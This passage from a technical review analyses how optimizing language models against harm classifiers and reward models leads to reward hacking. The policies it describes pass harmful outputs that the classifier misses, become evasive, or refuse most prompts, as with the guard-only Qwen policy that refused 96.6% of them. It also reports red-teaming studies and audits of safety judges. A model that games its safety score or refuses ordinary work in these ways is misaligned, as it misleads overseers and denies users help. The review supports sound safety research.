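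The increase with Beaver is small compared with the toy problem, and a second filter gave weaker evidence. With ShieldGemma in place of Llama Guard, the harmful share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. These rates exclude prompts for which no response passed the filter, and the share of such prompts fell from 14% to 1%. Counting all prompts, harmful selections rose from roughly 10% to 15%, partly because the system answered prompts it would otherwise have left unanswered.

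### A less aggressive choice among accepted outputs

The researchers also adapted the sampler from Huang and colleagues to filter-then-rank. Their version, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips the helpfulness scores to a fixed range of width R. It then gives each accepted output the weight

max(0, (clipped score − λ) / β),

where λ makes the weights average 1, and picks an output at random in proportion to its weight. A larger β makes the choice more even. A smaller β brings it closer to picking the winner outright.

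If a share κ of accepted outputs is harmful, the chance of returning one is at most

κ + √( (R/β) κ (1 − κ) ),

regardless of the number of draws. In the toy problem κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, so the bound is 34%. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit in this case. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, or 5, so the harmful share can't exceed five times 2.5%, or 12.5%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With 8,192 draws it rose to 4.2% at a β of 0.1 and 15% at 0.02.

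The sampler doesn't identify which accepted outputs are harmful, so it weakens the reward model's ranking even when safe outputs rank higher. With Skywork and 256 draws, it returned harmful responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. With Beaver, its harm rate stayed closer to that of a random choice among accepted responses. The sampler is therefore useful mainly when a developer doesn't know how the reward model ranks harmful outputs that pass the filter. Labelling the top-ranked accepted outputs on a sample of prompts would help the developer find out.

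### A penalty instead of a filter

A developer can also combine the two scores into one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, rank draws by

helpfulness − λ × cost,

where a second model estimates the cost, a score for how harmful the response is. This λ has nothing to do with the floor in the samplers above. At zero, the method ranks by helpfulness alone, and as λ grows it approaches safety ranking.

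The developer sets a budget for the average cost and looks for the smallest λ that meets it. A binary search can find this λ because average cost never rises as λ increases in the idealized sampler that the method uses for calibration. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each and found the following values for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with best-of-20. Lower costs are safer, and negative costs are normal on this scale.

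| Cost budget | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | — |

Near the limit of what 20 draws can offer, further reductions in cost require a much larger λ. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten but lowers the average cost by only 0.14. A developer can therefore treat a sudden rise in λ as a sign that the base policy has few safer responses left to choose from.

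Unlike a filter, a penalty lets helpfulness make up for harm. At a λ of 0.6, a response that scores three points higher on helpfulness can still win with a cost up to five points higher. A limit on average cost also permits a few very harmful responses if the others are harmless enough, so a developer who wants to rule out severe harm still needs a threshold. With a penalty, selection also favors responses whose cost the cost model underestimates again.

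It is unclear whether the lower harm scores meant less real harm. Two Beaver models scored responses to 1,024 test prompts as very harmful when λ was zero and much safer at the calibrated value. However, GPT-4o mini's ratings of the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed with λ.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o mini mixed up safety and helpfulness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver judges. That could hide an improvement in safety that came with a loss of helpfulness. But the Beaver judges come from the same project as the preference data that trained the cost model, so they may share the cost model's mistakes, and some of the improvement they measured may be overoptimization. Without human ratings, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

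## Reinforcement learning against a harm classifier

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning starts each round from the policy the previous round produced. If the classifier slightly favours one kind of answer, this may barely affect a single choice among sixteen samples, but the effect can build up over hundreds of rounds.

### The training loop

In each round of reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues took 32 prompts and sampled eight responses to each from the current policy. Two fifths of the prompts in the pool were harmful, and the rest were borderline prompts or ordinary instructions. For a harmful prompt, the reward was one minus the probability, as estimated by the safety judge Jev, that the response helped to cause harm. For any other prompt, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, and some runs added a helpfulness score.

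The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the eight responses with one another. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), which also describes training with eight responses per prompt, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.000001).

Suppose a user asks for weapon instructions. Of the model's eight responses, six are refusals that score 0.98 and two are compliant responses that score 0.10. The average is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so each refusal has an advantage of +0.54 and each compliant response −1.62. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base policy, and the next round samples from the updated model. Lee and colleagues repeated this loop 300 times, using 76,800 responses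 per run.

Other developers combined safety and helpfulness in one reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a reward model on people's choices of the more helpful or the more harmful response. The reward was the model's score minus 0.001 times the KL divergence. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a one-point lead predicts that people will prefer a response 73% of the time. The researchers suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

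When a reward combines several scores, their weights affect which shortcuts earn a high reward. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful requests, the safety of the final answer counted for three quarters of the reward and the safety of the reasoning for one quarter. A response that spelled out the harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused would still earn 0.75 out of 1.

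### Fine-tuning on accepted samples

A simpler method than full reinforcement learning is to sample responses, keep the ones that pass the threshold, and train the model to imitate them. If the imitation were exact, the new model would produce the same distribution of responses as rejection sampling, without the extra draws. A second round at the same threshold would change nothing, because every response would already pass. No output would therefore become more than 1/a times as likely as it was originally, however many rounds the developer ran, where a is the original model's acceptance rate.

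Repeated rounds do compound if the developer keeps the best of n responses each time. If a fraction u of the base policy's outputs rank below a given response, then after one round of exact imitation a fraction uⁿ of the model's outputs do so, and after two rounds (uⁿ)ⁿ. After k rounds, sampling once from the model is equivalent to taking the best of nᵏ responses from the base policy.

Here is the case of best-of-4, if 0.1% of base outputs are false accepts that outscore everything else.

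| Rounds | Total draws per prompt | Equivalent single selection | KL (nats) | Share of false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 8 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 6% |
| 4 | 16 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 23% |
| 5 | 20 | best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 64% |
| 6 | 24 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 | 98% |

A single best-of-20 selection uses as many draws as five rounds but raises false accepts to only 2%. In practice, imitation is less exact, and a round can only reinforce outputs that appear in the samples. With 10,000 prompts and four draws each, the first round would contain about 40 of these false accepts, which is enough to start the process. The one-in-a-million output from the earlier example would probably be missing at first, but later rounds could reach it by reinforcing similar outputs.

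Reinforcement learning takes many smaller steps and also uses rejected responses, which GRPO makes less probable and imitation leaves out. In a very rough comparison based on how often crowdworkers preferred the models' answers for helpfulness, Bai, Jones and colleagues judged that their reinforcement-learning models did about as well as best-of-64 or better.

### When the score stops giving a signal

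GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so if all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a reward of one for a pass and zero for a fail, this happens more often as training reduces the share of responses the classifier flags. When the classifier flags 20% of responses to a prompt, all eight pass 17% of the time. This rises to 66% when it flags 5%, and to 92% when it flags 1%.

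Harm that the classifier misses can remain after this training. Suppose that 4% of the base policy's responses are harmful and flagged, while another 1% are false accepts. Training can remove the 4%, but the reward doesn't discourage the 1%, because those responses already receive the maximum score. If a false accept is in the same group as a flagged response, it even gets a positive advantage. Once the flagged responses are gone, the updates stop and the false accepts remain.

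Developers can avoid wasting computation on such groups. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sampled eight responses to each prompt before training and dropped prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. Latif and colleagues addressed groups in which every response is unsafe. During training, they added an instruction to assess each request and refuse to give harmful help, so that some responses would be safe enough to learn from. They removed the instruction for testing. Neither measure creates a training signal against harmful responses that the classifier wrongly accepts.

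A continuous score rarely produces exact ties, but GRPO magnifies the tiny, noisy differences between scores near 1. If seven responses score 0.999 and one scores 0.998, dividing by the standard deviation gives the lowest response an advantage of −2.47, almost exactly what it would get if it had scored 0 and the others 1. GRPO would therefore penalize a slight difference in wording as strongly as it would penalize weapon instructions.

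Rounding the scores would help here, as it does in best-of-n, but coarse rounding also discards useful information. In some runs, Lee and colleagues replaced Jev's probability with a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5, so a response that Jev scored as 49% likely to be harmful received the full reward. Hidden harm rose in these runs, as mentioned earlier. There were only two of them, both on the same Llama model, so the result may not hold for other models or cut-offs.

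### Scoring with a second preference model

To find out when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, Bai, Jones and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against one reward model and also scored them with the other.

The reward model used in training and the held-out reward model gave the largest policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model scored it higher. Larger reward models were more robust. Small policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly under a 52-billion-parameter model.

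The second judge was a closely related model. Splitting the data between two reward models catches errors that depend on which examples each was trained on, but not errors that both halves share, such as a habit among raters of marking evasive answers as harmless. Bai, Jones and colleagues note that the test is not conclusive, because the two models may make the same errors. The 150,000 samples are therefore better read as an upper bound on when overoptimization began than as an estimate. The reward covered helpfulness as well as harm.

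These runs also help explain why the gain in score grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence early in training. A small change to the policy raises the average score in proportion to the change. The KL divergence grows with the square of the change, because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy has not changed. Bai, Jones and colleagues infer that the policy had changed only a little for most of their training.

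The researchers also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it roughly every week on crowdworkers' comparisons of responses from the latest policies. Comparing responses became harder as the policies improved. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of held-out comparisons between responses from the original models, 70% for responses from best-of-n, and 67% for responses from policies trained this way. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore overstates its accuracy on optimized ones.

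A controlled test compared a policy trained on 44,000 of the original comparisons with one trained on the same number split equally among all three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, but they judged only helpfulness.

### What over-trained harmlessness looks like

At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the comparison data, while helpfulness scores were still well inside the usual range.

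They traced the problem to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers had tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored very well. A harm classifier trained on yes/no labels has the same weakness, because such labels can't rank two safe responses. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

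In a second Anthropic project, people judged only helpfulness, and a language model made the harmlessness comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles and asked the model which of two responses better followed a randomly chosen principle. They then trained a reward model on the answers and used it for reinforcement learning. When they trained for too long, the policy became overly harsh towards users who made harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses. The researchers base this finding on their own reading of the outputs and give no count.

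When the language model reasoned before choosing, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100%, and policies trained on such labels became more extreme. To counter this, the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. On the scale that Anthropic used for reward scores, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of ln 99, or 4.6 points, between two responses, and a 60% preference to a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.4 points. The limit therefore greatly reduces the reward for an extreme response without changing the order of the responses.

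*Constitutional AI* compares crowdworkers' ratings with a language model's harm scores for a policy trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm. The crowdworkers' ratings of harmlessness declined late in training, but the harm predicted by the model, on a scale from 0 to 4, kept falling over the same training. The model scored 256 responses to each of 64 prompts.

Some of the divergence in this apparent overoptimization comes from a change in what raters were supposed to reward, so it doesn't show that real harm increased. In the older data that trained the reward model, raters had compared responses only on harmfulness, which favoured evasion. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and they suspect that the policy had become more evasive.

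### A guard model as the only reward

The Qwen team's experiment tests optimization against a harm classifier more directly, because the reward was based on a guard model's classification. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, on harmful requests, many of them disguised. Under the guard-only reward, a response earned one point if Qwen3Guard classified both the reasoning and the answer as safe, and zero otherwise.

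A hybrid reward used a second model's helpfulness score instead, but capped it at −5 for refusals and at −10 for unsafe responses. The team used two other models, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B, as judges to avoid grading the policy with the model used to train it. No people rated the outputs. The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. These are the results without written reasoning.

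| Policy | Unsafe according to Qwen3-235B | Unsafe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 0.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 13.5% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

The guard-only policy got its near-perfect score by refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't separate refusals of harmful prompts, which are usually welcome, from refusals of benign ones. If the reported refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones. But its win rate on a general chat benchmark fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%, and its mathematics score did not fall, so it was not refusing everything. It had probably learned to refuse anything that resembled the training prompts, all of which were harmful.

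Blanket refusal is easy to detect from the refusal rate. Hidden harm is a greater worry with the hybrid policy, which answers most prompts. Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of its responses as unsafe and WildGuard 1.9%, so WildGuard must have passed at least 86% of the responses that Qwen3-235B flagged. Before training, the corresponding minimum was only 33%. Training reduced harm according to both judges, but the remaining harm may be mostly of a kind that one of them doesn't detect. Without human labels, we can't tell whether WildGuard misses real harm or Qwen3-235B is too strict.

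The hybrid reward may encourage risky answers. Suppose a safe, helpful answer scores 0, a refusal scores −5 and an unsafe answer scores −10. Attempting an answer then has a higher expected reward than refusing as long as the guard flags the attempt less than half the time. Lowering that threshold to 5% would require a score of −100 for unsafe answers. The actual scores vary with the answer, but the caps seem lenient for prompts where a mistake could do serious harm.

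### Runs with independent judges in 2026

By the usual overall measures, which again relied on models as judges, the policies that Lee and colleagues trained became much safer. After training, the reference judge, Qwen3Guard, passed 96.3% to 98.5% of responses to harmful prompts across the five runs on Llama-3.1-8B with the plain probability reward. When the reward included the helpfulness term, HarmBench attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, down from 28.7% before training, according to HarmBench's own classifier.

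In the human audit, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps. Among the responses that Jev had passed with high confidence and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they called only 13.3% harmful. By this measure, most of Qwen3Guard's flags for hidden harm late in training were false alarms. This is reassuring about the level of hidden harm, but it makes the trend less certain because Lee and colleagues have no human labels from early in training. If the false-alarm rate changed as the policy changed, Qwen3Guard's counts could rise or fall without any change in real harm.

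Sending doubtful cases to another judge didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues sent responses to GPT-4o mini when Jev's confidence was below 0.93, so harmful responses that Jev rated safe with higher confidence never reached the second judge. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut these misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful responses in a human-labelled test set, but it sent 63% of all responses to the second judge. Even that might not help late in training, since GPT-4o mini flagged none of the ten harmful responses from the audit that Jev had confidently rated safe.

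Latif and colleagues also report a large drop in unsafe responses, but they used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge in both training and testing. The drop could therefore reflect real safety gains, skill at satisfying that judge, or both. They acknowledge that whether an independent judge would also find gains remains an open question.

A second judge also needs to check for the right failures. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, the evaluation judge checks for generic or irrelevant answers, unnecessary refusals, short templated refusals and answers that are safe but unhelpful. Its instructions say that refusing a truly risky request is not an exploit. A judge that checked only for harm would miss every failure on that list. Those failures make the model less helpful, whereas answers that hide harm from the classifier,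 for instance by switching languages, put people at risk, so a developer should count the two kinds separately.

### Whether a KL penalty protects a bounded score

The KL penalty is the obvious safeguard, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that heavy-tailed reward errors can make it fail. In the proof, a new policy makes extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose that the reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy, and that the new policy raises this probability to 10/t while leaving relative probabilities otherwise unchanged. Each output with such an error earns at least t, so together these outputs contribute at least 10 to the average reward.

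At t = 1,000, the new policy gives such outputs 1% of the time, and its KL divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them once in 100,000 responses, and the KL is 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. Increasing t further keeps this gain while the KL shrinks towards zero, so almost no KL penalty can rule the policy out. But the policy almost always behaves like the base model, so it is hardly more useful.

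A safety score between 0 and 1 can't have errors this large. A policy that gains 0.1 points from false accepts must produce them in at least 10% of its responses. Under the earlier bound for scores with a maximum, a policy at 0.0003 nats can raise its average score by at most 0.012. The paper lists a bounded reward as one way to prevent the failure.

The protection disappears if the developer uses the classifier's raw output, adds an unbounded helpfulness reward, or averages unbounded scores and then bounds only the average, since a few extreme scores can still dominate it. Even then, the theorem matters only if the errors have heavy tails. The researchers found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme score. Using the text they found in 1% of responses would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and gained about 0.02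 points.

The paper proves that weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if the score's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Without independence, this can fail even when light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the score's errors have variance 4 on outputs of roughly average quality and are zero on the rest. As the required score rises, the accepted outputs are increasingly average ones with large positive errors, and their quality falls back to the base policy's average. A harm classifier's errors also depend on quality, since only a harmful output can be a false accept.

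A bounded score has another drawback, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the paper's example, a trading program whose reward has a maximum and a minimum has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. Similarly, an insult and a working recipe for a weapon can both have a safety score of 0, so training treats them as equally bad even though the recipe could do far more damage.

For a bounded score, the size of the penalty matters more than the tails. With a penalty of β times the KL, the policy with the best total gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability times

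e^(score/β).

At β = 0.1, these weights are the same as in the earlier soft best-of-n example, where an output scoring 0.999 gets only 1.2 times the weight of one scoring 0.98. No output can become more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, but the odds of a harmful output that scores 0 against a safe one that scores 1 still fall by that factor. At β = 0.001, the value that Bai, Jones and colleagues used with their unbounded reward, the ratio between the weights for 0.999 and 0.98 rises to about 180 million, and there is no practical limit on how common an output can become.

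A developer who trains on a safety score can therefore use a much stronger penalty than is usual with reward models, provided that the algorithm doesn't rescale the scores as GRPO does. The penalty still doesn't distinguish a false accept from a safe response with the same score. In the reward-model experiments, the penalty achieved no more than stopping earlier would have. If the same is true for harm classifiers, the developer still needs human labels to find out when to stop.

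## What human raters found as optimization grew stronger

To find out when optimization stops reducing real harm, people have to rate outputs at several strengths of optimization. Welbl and colleagues did this for toxic text in 2021, using three methods alone and in combination. In later studies at Anthropic and DeepMind, people tried to provoke harmful answers from chatbots that used selection, reinforcement learning or both.

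### Three ways to reduce toxicity

The base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a large web corpus. The researchers trained three more models on data filtered at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, as described in the opening section. To filter outputs, they used a different classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned on labelled online comments, so that Perspective API could serve as a separate check. A continuation passed if BERT scored its toxicity below 0.01, and sampling stopped after at most four draws, as described earlier. The third method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes to lower predicted toxicity while keeping the next-word probabilities close to the original.

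For the automatic test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt. The first three columns of the table show how often at least one of the 25 had a Perspective toxicity score above 0.5. The last column gives the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and people's ratings in the human study.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
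| None | 16% | 44% | 87% | 0.49 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% | 0.38 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% | 0.29 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 5% | 25% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% | 0.17 |
| All three (data filter at 0.05) | 0% | 1% | 8% | 0.49 |

The output filter lowered the scores more than the strictest data filter did, although its KL from the base policy is at most 0.64 nats, compared with about 1.5 for the data filter. This is probably because an output filter acts directly on what the model writes, while a data filter affects it only indirectly, by limiting what the model learns.

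With no prompt, a 16% chance of at least one flagged output in 25 means that about 0.7% of individual outputs were flagged, and a 1% chance means about 0.04%. At rates this low, Welbl and colleagues questioned whether further improvements in the score were meaningful and turned to human raters.

### What the raters found

The researchers prepared 300 continuations for each setting. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1%, and combined "toxic" and "very toxic". Because high toxicity scores were rare, they drew 15% of the samples from scores above 0.75 and 35% from scores below 0.25, then weighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling.

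The drop in Perspective scores reflected a real reduction in toxicity, since average human-judged toxicity fell along with the average score and the two measures ranked the methods in nearly the same order. In a smaller test where the models continued tweets, people rated 10–11% of the base policy's continuations toxic, compared with 2–4% after the strictest data filter.

After strong intervention, people judged most of the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. These included a description of a pale ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, which scored 0.95. This finding is based on about 45 samples for most settings. When the researchers combined all three methods, they found only three outputs above 0.75, too few to draw conclusions about the strongest intervention.

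This is over-flagging, the opposite of hidden harm. It can happen even if the classifier doesn't change, because once an intervention removes most of the toxic outputs, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier still flags.

A sample of flagged outputs can reveal only false positives, because the classifier has already called every output in it harmful. Any harm the classifier missed would be among the outputs with low toxicity scores, and the raters saw about 105 of these per setting. Even if they had found no toxic text among them, the true share could have been almost 3%. The raters could easily have missed harm in 1% of outputs, which would be about 25 times the share of flagged outputs that remained in unprompted text after output filtering.

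The correlations between classifier scores and human ratings give mixed evidence on whether a classifier's scores become less informative when a developer optimizes against them. If optimization has this effect, each classifier's correlation should fall more under its own filter than under the other's. Under the strictest data filter, which used Perspective, Perspective's correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.30 and BERT's from 0.59 to 0.54. Under the output filter, which used BERT, Perspective's fell to 0.35 and BERT's was 0.62. With 300 samples per setting, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the smaller differences may be chance.

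### The cost for marginalized groups

False alarms fell disproportionately on text that mentions minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the base policy's outputs, but in 4.1% of those flagged (scored above 0.5). After the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. This sevenfold rise would result if the total number of flagged outputs fell to about a seventh while the number containing the word stayed the same. One of the researchers read 50 flagged outputs that mentioned identity terms like this one and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

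The data filters also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. The base policy had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among four American ethnic groups, the base policy was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on this text the most. Filtering also widened an existing gap in loss between tweets in African-American English and tweets in White-aligned English. Perspective gave 27.9% of the African-American English tweets a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets, so a filter based on its scores probably removes more text in African-American English.

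Perspective scores and human ratings also differed for the models' continuations of these tweets. With the strictest data filter, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 22% of African-American English tweets and 14% of White-aligned tweets. Human raters put the average toxicity of the continuations at 2% and 4% respectively, with standard errors of 3 and 4 points. The human ratings therefore don't support the classifier's ranking, but with only 100 samples per group they can't rule out a moderate difference.

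Raters who judge one output at a time can't tell what a model has stopped writing. Raters here found the filtered models' outputs about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the base policy's. But on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from a long passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% after the strictest data filter. An unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters scored 41.9%. A standard measure can also miss this kind of damage, as the low loss bound for output filters described earlier shows.

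### Selection and reinforcement learning under attack

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study at Anthropic, compared best-of-16 selection with reinforcement learning. Both methods optimized a preference model trained on people's choices between two answers, not an off-the-shelf guard model trained on yes/no labels. In the study, 324 crowdworkers talked with the chatbots, tried to make them say harmful things, and rated their own success from 0 to 4, without knowing which model they were talking to.

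The chatbots had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Each of the three best-of-16 models faced between 1,263 and 1,445 attacks, and each of the three trained with reinforcement learning faced between 2,292 and 3,081.

The best-of-16 procedure was slightly weaker than always choosing the best of 16 answers. The crowdworker saw the two answers that the preference model ranked least harmful of the 16, and picked the more harmful of the two. If the crowdworker always agreed with the preference model's ranking, the result would be the second-best of 16 answers, at a KL of 1.3 nats instead of 1.84.

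The best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack by the crowdworkers' own ratings, which showed no clear trend with model size for any method. Larger reinforcement-learning models were less harmful by the preference model's scores, however. At 52 billion parameters, the reinforcement-learning model's average score matched that of best-of-16.

The preference model's scores improved with model size, while the human ratings showed no clear improvement. This resembles overoptimization but is weak evidence for it, because the comparison varied model size, not optimization strength. Ganguli and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning explicitly trains a model to score well on the preference model, so good scores are expected.

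The researchers believe that the best-of-16 models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, possibly because 16 sampled answers will often include at least one evasive answer, which the preference model can then select every time. They base this belief on reading the conversations and don't report a count. Such evasiveness makes the models less helpful, but it is not hidden harm.

The success ratings were unreliable. Three reviewers rated 1,000 attacks on 52-billion-parameter models, half on a model that was only prompted and half on one trained with reinforcement learning. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers had a kappa of 0.49. The researchers also doubted that crowdworkers could always judge technical answers, since someone who knows little chemistry can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work.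 About 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, but adjusting for differences in their skill did not change the main results.

### Selection and training together

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, combined selection with reinforcement learning in Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 70 billion parameters. A preference model predicted which answer people would choose, and a rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken each of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Reinforcement learning used the sum of the two models' scores, rescaled to be comparable. At test time, Sparrow also generated eight answers and returned the one with the highest combined score.

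The researchers assigned each rater one rule and asked them to try to make the chatbot, Sparrow, break it and then judge whether they had succeeded. With reinforcement learning and best-of-8 together, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of conversations. This combination did best overall on both rule-breaking and rater preference. Best-of-8 consistently made answers more popular with raters, and reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking compared with the original model.

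To measure helpfulness, the raters compared each system's answers with those of two simpler versions, starting from 200 ordinary questions and remarks. A chatbot that refused everything would have done badly, so Sparrow's low rate of rule-breaking can't come from blanket refusal. But the test would not detect a chatbot that answered ordinary questions well and became evasive under attack.

The choice of score affected the results as much as the method did. Training only on the preference model made people like the answers much more, but the chatbot also broke more rules. Adding either the rule model to the reward or adversarial conversations to the training lowered the rate of rule-breaking, and adding both gave the lowest rate.

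Sparrow improved on some rules but not others, which the overall figure of 8% does not show. It remained vulnerable on stereotypes, subtle slights, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that they collected fewer labels for these rules to protect the raters' well-being. That reason fits the reward-model experiments, in which optimizing against a score trained on little data improved true quality only slightly.

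The researchers asked some raters to provoke any kind of harm from the original model, instead of a particular one. At least 19 of 566 such conversations (about 3%) contained harm that none of the specific rules covered. Reinforcement learning does not directly discourage such harm, but the researchers did not measure whether it became more common after training.

Reinforcement learning also increased bias, a harm that single conversations rarely reveal. On a test with ambiguous questions about social groups, where "I don't know" is the right answer, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every answer reinforces a stereotype. The increase seems to have come largely from the trained chatbot answering more often instead of declining.

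### How judges' errors change after selection

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a more recent audit, checks automated safety judges against human labels. Its 6,642 outputs came from four open models that the researchers had tried to provoke into harmful answers. One judge had already flagged them all as harmful. People rated the outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful.

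By this standard, 1,437 of the flagged outputs were harmful and 5,205 were not, so 78% were false alarms. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as false alarms, but it also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common, which is consistent with the counts.

The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a subset of outputs that the first judge had flagged, half of which were harmful. On average, the four judges did only slightly better than guessing. A judge that always agreed with the first would flag every output in this subset and be right exactly half the time. The result therefore shows that a second judge adds little information about outputs the first has flagged, but it doesn't show that safety judges are no better than guessing on ordinary outputs.

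Accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. For answers to unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time with one model and 58% with another. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge, one of the four judges, ranked a random harmful output above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

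The audit also shows that searching through many outputs can select for a judge's errors. One procedure drew up to 10,000 outputs per request to find ones that a judge called harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest apparent success rate of all the procedures tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless outputs will produce about ten false alarms, and almost certainly at least one, which is enough for the search to count as a success.

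A search for high harm scores finds false alarms, which are harmless outputs that the classifier flags. Best-of-n searches for high safety scores instead, so by the same reasoning it should find false accepts, which are harmful outputs that the classifier passes. The audit can't confirm this because people labelled only flagged outputs. In the procedures that optimized in steps, people rated the flagged outputs about as harmful in the late steps as in the early ones.

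Using several judges did not remove these errors. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% when all the other judges had misjudged an output, so a vote would often have confirmed the mistake.

### Comparing the human data with the predicted curves

The human ratings support the early part of the predicted curves, where true harm falls as the classifier score improves. Welbl and colleagues found this at several optimization strengths, and the optimized chatbots in the Anthropic and DeepMind studies were harder to provoke into harmful responses than the originals. Harm also fell with Redwood's injury filter, which applied well under one nat of optimization.

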